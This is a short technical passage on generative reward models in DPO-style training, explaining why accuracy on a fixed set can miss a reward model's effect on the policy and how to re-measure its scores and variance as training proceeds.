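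*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why accuracy on a fixed set can miss much of a reward model's effect on training. In DPO-style training on fresh answers, a wrong label changes the update by β times the gradient of the policy's margin on that pair. Two reward models with the same error rate can therefore push the policy in different directions if their errors fall on different pairs. The reward model can also affect which pairs stay in the training data, because the method drops pairs on which the judge's verdicts cancel out. The paper did not measure how much each effect contributes.

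A sample of the policy's answers also goes out of date as the policy changes, so a developer has to repeat the measurements during training. Ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate the reward model's average score and its variance, without any labels. Measuring accuracy and calibration on the same answers requires human judgements or a program that can check the results.
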